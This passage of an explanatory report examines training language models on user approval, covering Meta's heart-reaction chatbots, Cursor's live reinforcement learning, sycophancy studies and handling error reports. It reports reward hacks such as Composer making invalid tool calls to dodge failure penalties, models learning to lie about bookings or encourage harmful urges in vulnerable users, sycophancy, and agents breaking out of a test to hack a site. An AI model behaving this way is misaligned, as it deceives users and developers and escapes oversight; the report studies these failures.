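P[Love] also gave proper refusals lower scores, because users seldom heart a refusal, even a correct one, and the training data records a missing heart as 0. Han and colleagues tried to filter out these examples with a small safety classifier, but this barely helped. They kept the data and relied on the separate safety reward, which prevented most of the damage. Safety violations rose by a little over one percentage point in both heart-trained versions, and tripling the weight on hearts did not increase them further.

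### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor published its research posts before SpaceX bought the company for $60 billion, a deal covered in The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. The product is now called Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

Before its agent, Cursor trained its autocomplete model, Tab, on live reactions. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

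0.75p − 0.25(1−p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore gets the most reward by showing a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. Developers can change this threshold by adjusting the two rewards. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and other factors.

Training on these rewards is valid only for actions that the current version chose, so every update makes the existing data outdated. Cursor had to release each new version and wait for new user reactions, which took 1.5 to 2 hours in a product with more than 400 million requests a day.

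Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learns mostly in simulation. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), it practises coding tasks in close copies of real sessions and is rewarded for correct, concise code, as well as for style and communication. A simulated computer behaves much like a real one, but a programmer is far harder to simulate, which is the main reason Jackson and colleagues give for adding live training.

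In each live training cycle, Cursor gathers billions of tokens of interaction with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards. It uses these rewards to adjust the model's weights, then tests the result, partly on CursorBench, a set of tasks drawn from its engineers' work. If the tests show no significant regressions, Cursor releases the new version. Programmers usually respond within an hour of an edit, so a five-hour cycle can keep the data almost entirely on-policy, meaning that it comes from the same version that is being updated.

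In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates, sample sizes or confidence intervals. Part of the reward came from edits, so the rise in kept edits may show that training hit its target but not that the code improved. Faster responses may also have prevented some complaints.

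Live training also produced two reward hacks. One involved the tool calls Composer makes to read files or run commands. Cursor at first discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer could avoid the penalty for failing a task by making one. Invalid calls became more common on tasks where Composer was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

The clarifying questions described earlier had a similar cause. Under the Tab rewards, attempting a task with a 20% chance of success has an average reward of −0.05, so the model scores higher by doing nothing. Cursor wants this from autocomplete, where showing nothing is often right. But someone who asks an agent to change code usually wants an edit, so Cursor had to change Composer's reward.

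### Whether a reward hack works as a bug report

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking than simulation does, but argue that hacks are harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users have work to finish and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" that helps Cursor improve its training. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model.

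That last condition assumes what is in doubt, since reward hacking happens where the reward differs from what users want. Cursor's own cases don't fit the argument very well either. The team found through monitoring that the model was asking too many clarifying questions, and Jackson and colleagues do not mention complaints. With broken tool calls, programmers presumably saw that the task had failed, but the pipeline discarded those examples, so the programmers' displeasure could not affect the reward.

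A hack can work as a bug report only if users can see the failure and the developer records their reaction. Programmers notice when an agent stops editing. They are much less likely to notice a security hole in code that runs, or a test the agent has weakened so that it passes. When they miss the problem, they keep the edit, and the model is rewarded for it.

Meta's users could see the model's goodbyes, but the version that said goodbye most often still received the most heart reactions. Hearts can show delight but not annoyance, because annoyed users leave no heart and neither do nearly all satisfied users.

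GitHub's experience with its coding assistant, Copilot, offers some support for Cursor's argument. In *The road to better completions*, GitHub explains that it first tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, which can favour many short, simple suggestions. Users told GitHub that this was not what they needed, and it added other targets, including the number of characters that people accept and then keep. Their complaints worked as bug reports, but they reached GitHub separately from the acceptance rate, which would have looked healthy on its own. With the new model, users kept 20% more characters and the acceptance rate was 12% higher. During reinforcement learning, an early version also exploited the reward by writing overlong completions full of comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary ones.

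Cursor has also caught hacks without users' help. While training Composer 2 in simulation, its researchers saw the model write long reasoning in code comments and, at times, use only the terminal instead of its other tools. They added rewards to discourage these habits. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes exercises in which the model had to rebuild a program's missing feature. In one case it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside company's programming interface. Cursor found these shortcuts with AI monitoring tools. It could not have detected them from the score alone, a problem Jackson and colleagues warn about, and users would probably not have reported them because the finished feature would have worked.

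It is unclear whether the five-hour loop still runs. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. It also inserted short hints where the model had gone wrong and trained the model towards the answers it would give with the hint. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar method, but they take the hint from the user's next message, while Cursor constructs it. For the next model, described in *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor used trillions of tokens of data on how developers and agents work, then applied reinforcement learning on specially built problems. Cursor does not mention rewards from live users in either announcement.

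### How much weight, how often and how directly

A developer who adds approval to other rewards has to decide how much it should count. If the rewards are simply added together, a change to an answer pays off whenever

(approval weight × gain in approval score) > (helpfulness weight × loss in helpfulness score).

Suppose that a needless goodbye adds 0.5 to the approval score and takes 0.1 off the helpfulness score. With a helpfulness weight of 0.7, the goodbye raises the combined score once the approval weight exceeds 0.14, so a weight of 0.1 discourages it and 0.3 encourages it. In Meta's training, however, each reward scored only its own prompts. No helpfulness score counted against a goodbye on the prompts scored for hearts, so the word became almost three times as common even at an approval weight of 0.1.

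A weight that works well in one system is little guide to the right weight in another, because doubling every approval score has the same effect as doubling the weight. Han and colleagues recommend trying several weights, and judged 0.1 the better balance of the two they tested. For future work, they suggest rewarding an answer for hearts only if its helpfulness score is already high. When the scores are simply added, a high enough approval score can make up for any loss of helpfulness. A minimum helpfulness score would prevent this, so a goodbye in reply to gibberish should earn no reward for hearts.

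How often to update a model depends heavily on the feedback signal. Jackson and colleagues favour short cycles because they limit overshoot, but these need plenty of feedback. At the rate Meta's users give hearts, a developer would need about 6 million prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% change in hearts. By comparison, Tab receives more than 30 million requests in two hours.

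Longer tasks will make fast updates harder. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background and return to the user every few hours or less, which would give them fewer but clearer user judgments, each on a finished piece of work. The training described in SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) already emphasized problems that take many hours. If a task lasts eight hours and the model is updated every five, the user's feedback arrives after a newer version has replaced the one that started the task.

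The developer must also choose between training directly on approval and using it only to select examples. A single round of selection can make a trait only so much more common. If 1% of answers contain a needless goodbye and the reward model always prefers them, taking the best of four raises their share to 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%. Meta's training on heart reactions repeated such selections over thousands of steps, so the limit applied to each step, not to the final model. In its later work on character chatbots, Meta used predicted approval as a secondary score when selecting answers.

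A company can also keep approval out of training. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe how Cursor uses signals from real usage to judge changes to the software around its models. Han and colleagues propose using P[Love] to block releases that would reduce hearts, alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. A developer who uses P[Love] only to screen releases forgoes a 28% gain in hearts, but continues to use it under the conditions in which its 0.95 correlation was measured, on models that had not been trained to score well on it.

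## How approval amplifies existing behaviour

User approval changes how often a model gives answers it already produces, because approval can't reward an answer the model never gives. Even a small difference in approval can change those frequencies a great deal. When Meta trained a chatbot on users' heart reactions, for example, the chatbot said goodbye several times as often, though the original model already did so occasionally.

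### The formula

The size of the change follows from the usual training objective, average reward minus a KL penalty. Let b be the strength of the penalty (the β of the earlier formula), r(y) the reward for answer y to some question, and π_old the reference model. Training looks for the new probabilities π_new that maximise

Σ π_new(y) · r(y) − b · Σ π_new(y) · log[π_new(y) / π_old(y)].

Moving a little probability from one answer to another raises this total if r(y) − b · log[π_new(y) / π_old(y)] is larger for the answer that gains. Under the best policy no such move helps, so this quantity must be the same for every answer. Solving for π_new gives

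π_new(y) = π_old(y) · e^(r(y)/b) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. For two kinds of answer, Z cancels and the rule becomes

new odds = old odds × e^(difference in reward / b).

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are agreeable and the rest are candid. Users approve of agreeable answers 60% of the time and candid ones 50% of the time, the reward is the chance of approval, and b is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by e^(0.1/0.1), or about 2.72. The odds rise from 0.67 to 1.81, and the share of agreeable answers rises from 40% to 64%. The effect of further training depends on the reference model.

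| Round | Agreeable share, reference fixed at the first model | Agreeable share, each round starting from the last model | Approval rate, each round starting from the last model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 54.0% |
| 1 | 64% | 64% | 56.4% |
| 2 | 64% | 83% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 64% | 93% | 59.3% |

If the reference is fixed, every round has the same best policy, so the share stops rising at 64%. If each new version becomes the reference for the next, the odds grow by the same factor each round. Three rounds with b = 0.1 then have the same effect as one round with b = 0.033, and ten rounds the same effect as one with b = 0.01.

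Approval rises by about five percentage points while the share of agreeable responses more than doubles. A developer who watched only the approval rate would see a modest, steady improvement.

If users instead preferred candid answers by the same margin, the same rule would reduce the agreeable share from 40% to 20%, then 8%, then 3%.

How much a habit gains in one round also depends on how common it is. If its share is p and k is the factor by which its odds grow, the gain is

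p(1−p)(k−1) / (1−p+kp).

With k = 2.72, a habit found in 1% of answers rises to 2.7%, one found in 40% rises to 64%, and one found in 90% rises to 96%. Moderately common habits gain the most percentage points. Rare habits grow fastest in proportion, almost tripling each round, and at first they compound as in a simple amplifying loop with g at about 1.7. Growth slows once a habit is common, because few other answers remain for it to replace.

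These figures assume that training reaches the best policy exactly and that nothing else changes between versions. Real training usually stops before reaching that policy. The figures also depend heavily on b. With b = 1, the agreeable share would rise only to 42% in the first round and take ten rounds to reach 64%.

### When a reward favours agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies this formula to answers given to people who hold a false belief. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the paper's β is 1/b.) It proves that training makes agreement more common exactly when agreement and e^(r/b) have a positive covariance among the old model's answers. In other words, agreeing answers must be over-represented among the high-scoring ones, and the highest scores count for more as b gets smaller.

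With a strong penalty, the kind of answer with the higher average reward becomes more common, but with a weak one, a few very popular answers can outweigh the average. Suppose every candid answer has a 50% chance of approval. Nine in ten agreeable answers have a 40% chance, and the rest are so flattering that users always approve. The average approval rate for agreeable answers is then 46%, so under a strong penalty (b = 1) their share falls from 40% to 39.5%. Under a weak penalty (b = 0.1) it rises to 91%, and nearly all of those answers are the very flattering kind.

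The reward usually comes from people's choices between pairs of answers. Shapira and colleagues show that, for a reward model that can fit those choices exactly, the average log-odds with which people prefer agreement to correction determines which of the two the reward favours. A strong dislike of a few agreeing answers can therefore outweigh a mild liking for most. If people choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in each of nine pairs and 5% of the time in a tenth, the average is slightly negative and the reward favours correction.

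Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake or answers that correct it. They took factual questions and added either a wrong suggestion from the user or an objection to a first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

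The researchers then had a different model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward score. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The reward thus favoured truthful answers on most prompts, but a model that had gone through full reinforcement learning was still more sycophantic overall than it had been before that training.

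Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.1 exactly cancels the difference in approval and keeps the agreeable share at 40%. The penalty does not reduce the sycophancy the model already had. It also requires software that can detect when a user is wrong and when an answer goes along with the mistake. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction in training.

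### Loops without a reward model

People can exert the same pressure by choosing which outputs to keep. Image generators such as Midjourney offer several versions of a picture, and users post their favourites online, where developers may later collect them as training data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that if people choose according to a fixed reward, repeated retraining on their choices maximises the expected reward, even though the training data contains no scores or rejected outputs.

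A small preference takes longer to have an effect when each new version of a model learns to reproduce people's choices. Suppose people choose between two random answers from the model, and when only one is agreeable, they pick it 55% of the time. If p is the share of answers that are agreeable, the next version's share is p + 0.1·p(1−p). A share that starts at 40% reaches 42% after one round and 93% after about 30.

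In practice a company also filters the outputs. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models a company that decides which outputs its model may learn from and a public that decides which ones stay in circulation. The paper proves that no such procedure based on Bradley–Terry choices can simultaneously preserve diversity, give both sides equal influence and make the result independent of the starting model.

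People's tastes may also change as they use the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) criticises earlier theory for treating preferences as fixed, since a model's outputs affect what people read and compare. If agreeable answers led users to expect agreement, the gap in approval would widen each round and the share would grow faster than in the worked example. If users tired of flattery, the gap would shrink and might reverse.

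### Whether users prefer agreement

All of this depends on which answers people like. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides the strongest experimental evidence that users favour agreement, at least when they ask about their own conduct.

One study first measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more than human advisers, who did so 39% of the time. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as deceiving someone or forging a signature. These rates exclude answers that took no clear position.

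Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where most people would think they were wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. One of these experiments also varied the reply's tone, and the other told some participants that a human had written the reply. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a supportive or a critical model. The table gives the estimated effect of supportive replies, in points on seven-point scales.

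| Outcome | Imagined dilemma, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dilemma, source varied (801 people) | Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
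| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All these effects were statistically significant. Neither a warmer tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Participants often called the agreeing model "objective" or "fair", so many probably did not realise they were rewarding agreement.

Each participant rated only one kind of reply, much as a chatbot user rates a single answer without seeing an alternative. But Cheng and colleagues compared approving replies only with disapproving ones. They had no neutral group, partly because people often took neutral replies as support, so the experiments don't show how users would rate a tactful answer that gave both sides of a quarrel. They also measured people's stated intentions after a single conversation.

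Cheng and colleagues trained no models, but they infer that optimising for user satisfaction has probably already made chatbots more agreeable. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for the GPT-4o update it withdrew.

The preference for agreement is weaker in the datasets that developers use to train reward models. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three of these datasets. In HH-RLHF, paid workers compared answers for Anthropic. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries chose among four answers. An AI grader scored how much each answer agreed with the user. The table shows how often people preferred the answer that agreed more.

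| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

When two answers differed in how agreeable they were, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The worked example similarly assumes that when a user approves of only one of two answers, it is the agreeable one 60% of the time. A modest preference can therefore produce strong amplification if the penalty is weak and there are many rounds.

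Much of this preference is harmless, because agreement is the right response to a true statement. The gap was about 14 points for valid factual claims in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a reward model may learn to favour agreement in general, even where agreement is mostly appropriate.

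Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three datasets to live user approval, and it has by far the largest gap for invalid moral claims. Shapira and colleagues predict something like this, conjecturing that people favour agreement most when they judge answers to their own prompts because they may share a mistake in the prompt. The datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

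Some users object to sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed it, stopped conversing with the AI and used it only for practical tasks. This helps to correct the model only if the developer learns why they withdrew. Otherwise, the people who still rate conversations will on average like agreement more than earlier raters did, and the approval gap will widen.

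### What approval has to work with

Models are already quite sycophantic before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. They measured whether a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, sided with the user's stated opinions, and avoided challenging people who asked for personal advice.

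After supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of earlier training data probably matters more than human preferences.

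This is good evidence that preference training did not cause most of the sycophancy in these models. It is weaker evidence about feedback loops, because each model went through only one stage of preference training, without repeated rounds of reactions from its own users. The formula also doesn't predict that a behaviour will always increase, since the direction depends on what the preferences reward. When a behaviour is already very common, even a clear preference for it can increase it only slightly. On the opinion test, SmolLM3 sided with the user 91.8% of the time both before and after preference training.

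Studies disagree about where in training sycophancy starts, partly because they measure different behaviours. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 versions of open models, from the original pretrained models to the released ones. Claims in the prompt already influenced every pretrained model's answers, and had more influence if they came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But pretrained models mostly kept their answer when the user merely objected, whereas every later version changed its answer more often than the pretrained model it came from. When the user also named an alternative, most of the later models abandoned answers they had been confident in about as readily as ones they had been unsure of.

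An AI judge can also push a model towards agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as empathy and social harmony, and had a judge turn them into grading criteria. They then trained a small Llama model for 1,000 steps with criteria that either emphasised or suppressed these values. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the criteria emphasised them. Replacing users with an AI judge therefore removes the pressure towards agreement only if the developer words the criteria carefully.

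### Fifteen versions at Meta

The fullest public account of a company repeating the feedback loop many times is of Meta's character chatbots. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions, developed between January 2024 and April 2025. The first seven preceded a public launch in July 2024, and Meta released the other eight to users afterwards.

In each cycle, the team sampled recent conversations, removed near-duplicates and limited any one character to 3% of the sample. Annotators compared pairs of answers, and the team trained reward models on their choices. The team then generated several answers to recent prompts, kept the best-scoring ones, and used them with other data to fine-tune Llama 3.1 70B. Next, it trained the model briefly on preferred and rejected answers, mainly to fix safety and style problems, and then applied reinforcement learning. Finally, it ran a seven-day A/B test of the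 new version, usually with 10% of traffic in each group.

This cycle falls between the two cases in the worked example. Each version starts from the same Llama model, so the weights don't carry every earlier change forward. But the training examples come from recent models' answers to recent conversations, so habits can pass between versions through the data. During reinforcement learning, the KL reference is a moving average of the starting model and later checkpoints, so it gradually follows the policy.

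Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement. Meta measured breadth (how regularly people used the chatbots during the test week) and depth (how active people were if they used the chatbots at all). Version 11 raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%, while version 14 raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%. Much of the gain came from recent data. When the team trained the same checkpoint on prompts from the latest model's conversations instead of older prompts, depth was 10.6% higher.

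Version 12 failed in the A/B test, where breadth hardly changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. A reward model trained on user traffic rated its answers better than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%, but a second reward model, trained on conversations from internal testing, did so only 43.7% of the time.

Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the chatbot into answers that the user-traffic model could not judge reliably. They also found that a reward model can become outdated quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of comparisons from that period, but on only 57.2% of those collected the next month, where guessing would give 50%. When a new version of a chatbot earns unusually high scores, its answers are often unlike any that the reward model learned from.

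Meta now aims to keep a new version's reward-model win rate below 65%, and ideally around 60%. The 65% limit is a rule of thumb based on one failure. Meta also treats a large gap between the two reward models as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within these limits and engagement rose again, although the team changed its annotation guidelines and data at the same time.

The limit also applies to only one step at a time. On a Bradley–Terry scale, a version that beats its predecessor 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1. Over eight such steps, the odds would multiply to about 26 to 1, so the last version would beat the original about 96% of the time. A developer who wants to limit total drift must also compare each candidate with a much older version.

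Version 12 also used far more emojis. In one test of how such habits spread, Meta removed every emoji from the answers before the reward model scored them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning.

Nie and colleagues attribute the increase in emoji use to the conversations used as prompts. A language model tends to imitate the style of earlier turns, and many of those turns contained emojis from earlier versions of the chatbot. This creates a loop that bypasses the reward model. Logged conversations containing one version's emojis become training prompts for the next version, which then uses even more.

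The reward may also have contributed indirectly. In the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, a trait becomes more common if it correlates with high reward, whether or not the reward model can detect it. If excited answers scored well and also tended to contain emojis, rewarding the excitement would have produced more emojis. Testing the same reward model on prompts without emojis would help separate the two explanations, but Nie and colleagues report no such comparison.

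Hiding a feature from the reward model does not ensure that it stays rare. Meta now also uses software to remove overused phrases from prompts and training examples. Its chatbot had been using "OMG" in 4.14% of answers and "mind blown" in 3.2%, and the software reduced such phrases by 60% in live traffic.

Meta tracked many other traits across the 15 versions. Nie and colleagues argue that this monitoring makes the process self-correcting, because a fault in one version usually faded within the next few. Their argument covers only faults that someone measures. The share of answers with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, which the team counted as an improvement, but none of the main response measures it lists would show whether the chatbot had also become more likely to agree with false claims.

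### Experiments with simulated users

Researchers cannot ethically train a chatbot on real people to see whether it learns to harm them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) therefore used language models to simulate the users. They had Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training, talk to these simulated users, then trained it on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations. They repeated the process with the latest version each time.

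| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Support for a harmful urge, such as drinking or theft | To encourage the urge |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success, or to discourage the booking |
| Advice about a risky choice | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
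| Political questions | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, showed the same tendency.

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users reward harmful encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to give the 2% harmful encouragement and kept answering the others appropriately. It could use background notes to tell the users apart, since these described some as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and others as independent. Williams and colleagues report that the result did not depend on labelling users as gullible.

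The other 98% offered so little protection because the amplification formula applies to each prompt separately, and a prompt includes whatever the model knows about the user. If the model can recognise a group, that group's approval shapes the answers its members receive, however small the group's share of all users. The average approval rate can look normal throughout, as can the results of a general test that omits those users' details.

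The remedies only partly worked. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this had little effect on the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. It did improve the model's scores on general tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which made the problem harder to detect. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but the model could still learn harmful habits from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying that a booking had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead.

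Simulated users can show what a training method does with a given pattern of rewards. Researchers can set the share of vulnerable users exactly, repeat the experiment and try dangerous conditions without hurting anyone. But the results are weak evidence of how many real people would reward the same behaviour, because the researchers decided what the simulated users would like. Williams and colleagues call the feedback in the risky-choice setting unrealistic, but they argue that their findings matter as long as a small minority of real users give such feedback.

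Language models also simulate users imperfectly. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users in tests of AI agents were unusually polite. When the researchers added an instruction to use "please", "thank you" and "sorry" sparingly, 11 of 18 tasks moved into a different difficulty group. The change made the simulation a better guide to results with Indian and Kenyan participants but a worse one for Nigerian participants. The results of training on simulated approval may therefore depend heavily on how researchers word the simulated users' instructions.

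The closest later experiment, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), includes a check with real people. It trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated audience members chose between pairs of messages, and the models learned from the messages they chose. Harmful content became more common in 9 of the 10 combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

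Most of these increases were small in absolute terms. Disinformation rose most in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.7% to 4.8%, but fell in Llama's from 7.8% to 5.5%. El and Zou trained for only one round and did not test whether the models singled out particular users. Their work therefore supports the general finding of Williams and colleagues but does not replicate the 2% result.

El and Zou also showed real people product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training. Participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), so what the model learned from simulated customers also appealed to human ones. Deception can explain little of that preference, because the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose only from 2.3% to 2.6% after training. Participants mostly preferred something else about the writing, and misrepresentation increased alongside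 it.

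## From an error report to a corrected model

A developer can train on a thumbs-up directly, by making the approved answer more likely. A thumbs-down is harder to use, because making one answer less likely leaves open which of the many other answers should replace it. Even a detailed complaint may be mistaken, or may concern a fault that lies outside the model. Handling an error report properly therefore takes six steps:

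1. Receive the report, with the conversation it refers to.
2. Confirm that an error occurred.
3. Find which part of the system caused it.
4. Write down what the system should have done.
5. Train the model, if the model was at fault.
6. Check the new version before releasing it.

A mistake at one step carries over into later steps. If a developer accepts a false report, a well-written correction and successful training will only teach the model the error more thoroughly.

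### Where reports come from

Anthropic gives users a thumbs-down button and, in its coding agent Claude Code, a command for reporting bugs. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company also invites outside developers and researchers to share their own tests of its models. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when its engineers may read conversations, especially ones nobody has reported, so a user's report can give them access they would otherwise lack.

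Staff can also look for errors without waiting for complaints. *WeVisOne-VL* (Liang, Pan and colleagues at Tencent, 2026) describes a model that locates objects in images. After each round of training, the team groups the model's errors by type, removes near-duplicates and reviews representative cases. Automated inspection uses software to search live conversations for failures. It can find errors that users did not notice or bother to report, which matters because some groups report errors less often than others.

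The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires developers of the most powerful models to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents through the confidential portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, the office must review developers' reports and, from 2027, produce anonymised yearly summaries.

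SB 53's reporting rules require developers to notify an authority of critical safety incidents, but not to retrain a model. Large developers must also publish and follow a plan for responding to these incidents, but the law lets them choose the remedy.

The law also covers very few errors. An incident qualifies if death or injury results from unauthorised access to a model's weights or from the developer losing control of the model. It also qualifies if a "catastrophic risk" causes harm, a term the law limits to risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The only other incidents that qualify are those in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that materially increases such a risk.

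When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, California said the incident fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53, its AI safety law, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed the law but then asked the state to strengthen it. New York and Illinois have also passed laws with incident-reporting rules, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. The everyday errors that developers correct by retraining, such as a chatbot mishandling a refund, fall far outside these laws' definitions of a reportable incident.

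### When the report is wrong

Developers cannot assume that a sincere report is accurate. In *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI*, Chen and Ma (2026) describe a system they built with Nashville's emergency communications department to train emergency call-takers. A language model plays the caller, and software grades the trainee against 1,651 protocol requirements. Over six months, 190 people used the system in 1,120 sessions and could report errors at any time.

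In 28.24% of the error reports, trainees blamed the system for their own mistakes. One trainee complained of receiving no credit for verifying a caller's address. In the recording, the trainee asked for the address, heard "123 Main Street" and moved on without confirming the spelling, checking the cross-streets or comparing the address with a map. The trainee believed that asking counted as verifying. If the developers had changed the software to match this report, it would have begun to approve calls that could send an ambulance to the wrong place.

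Chen and Ma therefore send every report to the department's quality-assurance staff before any developer acts on it. The staff see the recording, the activity log and the software's reason for the grade, and classify each report as a real fault or a trainee's mistake.

False reports also became more common as the exercises got harder. Chen and Ma rated difficulty by the number of protocol requirements, the number of departments involved and the caller's characteristics, such as age or distress. With each extra point of difficulty, trainees' scores fell by 6.7 percentage points and the rate at which they blamed the system rose by 2.6 percentage points. A developer who introduced harder exercises could therefore receive more error reports even if the software's accuracy had not changed.

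The 28% figure comes from one department and may not apply to ordinary chatbots, whose users are not graded. Chen and Ma attribute the false reports to stress, but trainees also have an obvious reason to dispute a bad mark. Most reports did not fall into this category, and the grading software does make mistakes. In a test on 1,244 real calls, it agreed with experts 94.3% to 95.9% of the time, so a developer who dismissed every complaint would have missed real faults.

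### When the report is right but looks like noise

Anthropic's experience in 2025 shows why developers may doubt accurate reports. In early August, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it did not open an investigation until late August. It found three infrastructure bugs. One of them, which began on August 5, initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. A routine change on August 29 greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31.

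The early complaints were easy to miss, probably because they added little to the total. If a faulty answer is ten times as likely as a normal one to draw a complaint, total complaints rise by only 7% when 0.8% of answers are faulty, compared with 144% when 16% are. A developer who waits for a clear increase in complaints may therefore overlook a serious fault that affects few users.

Anthropic's own tests did not reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company has since developed more sensitive tests and decided to run them continuously on its live systems.

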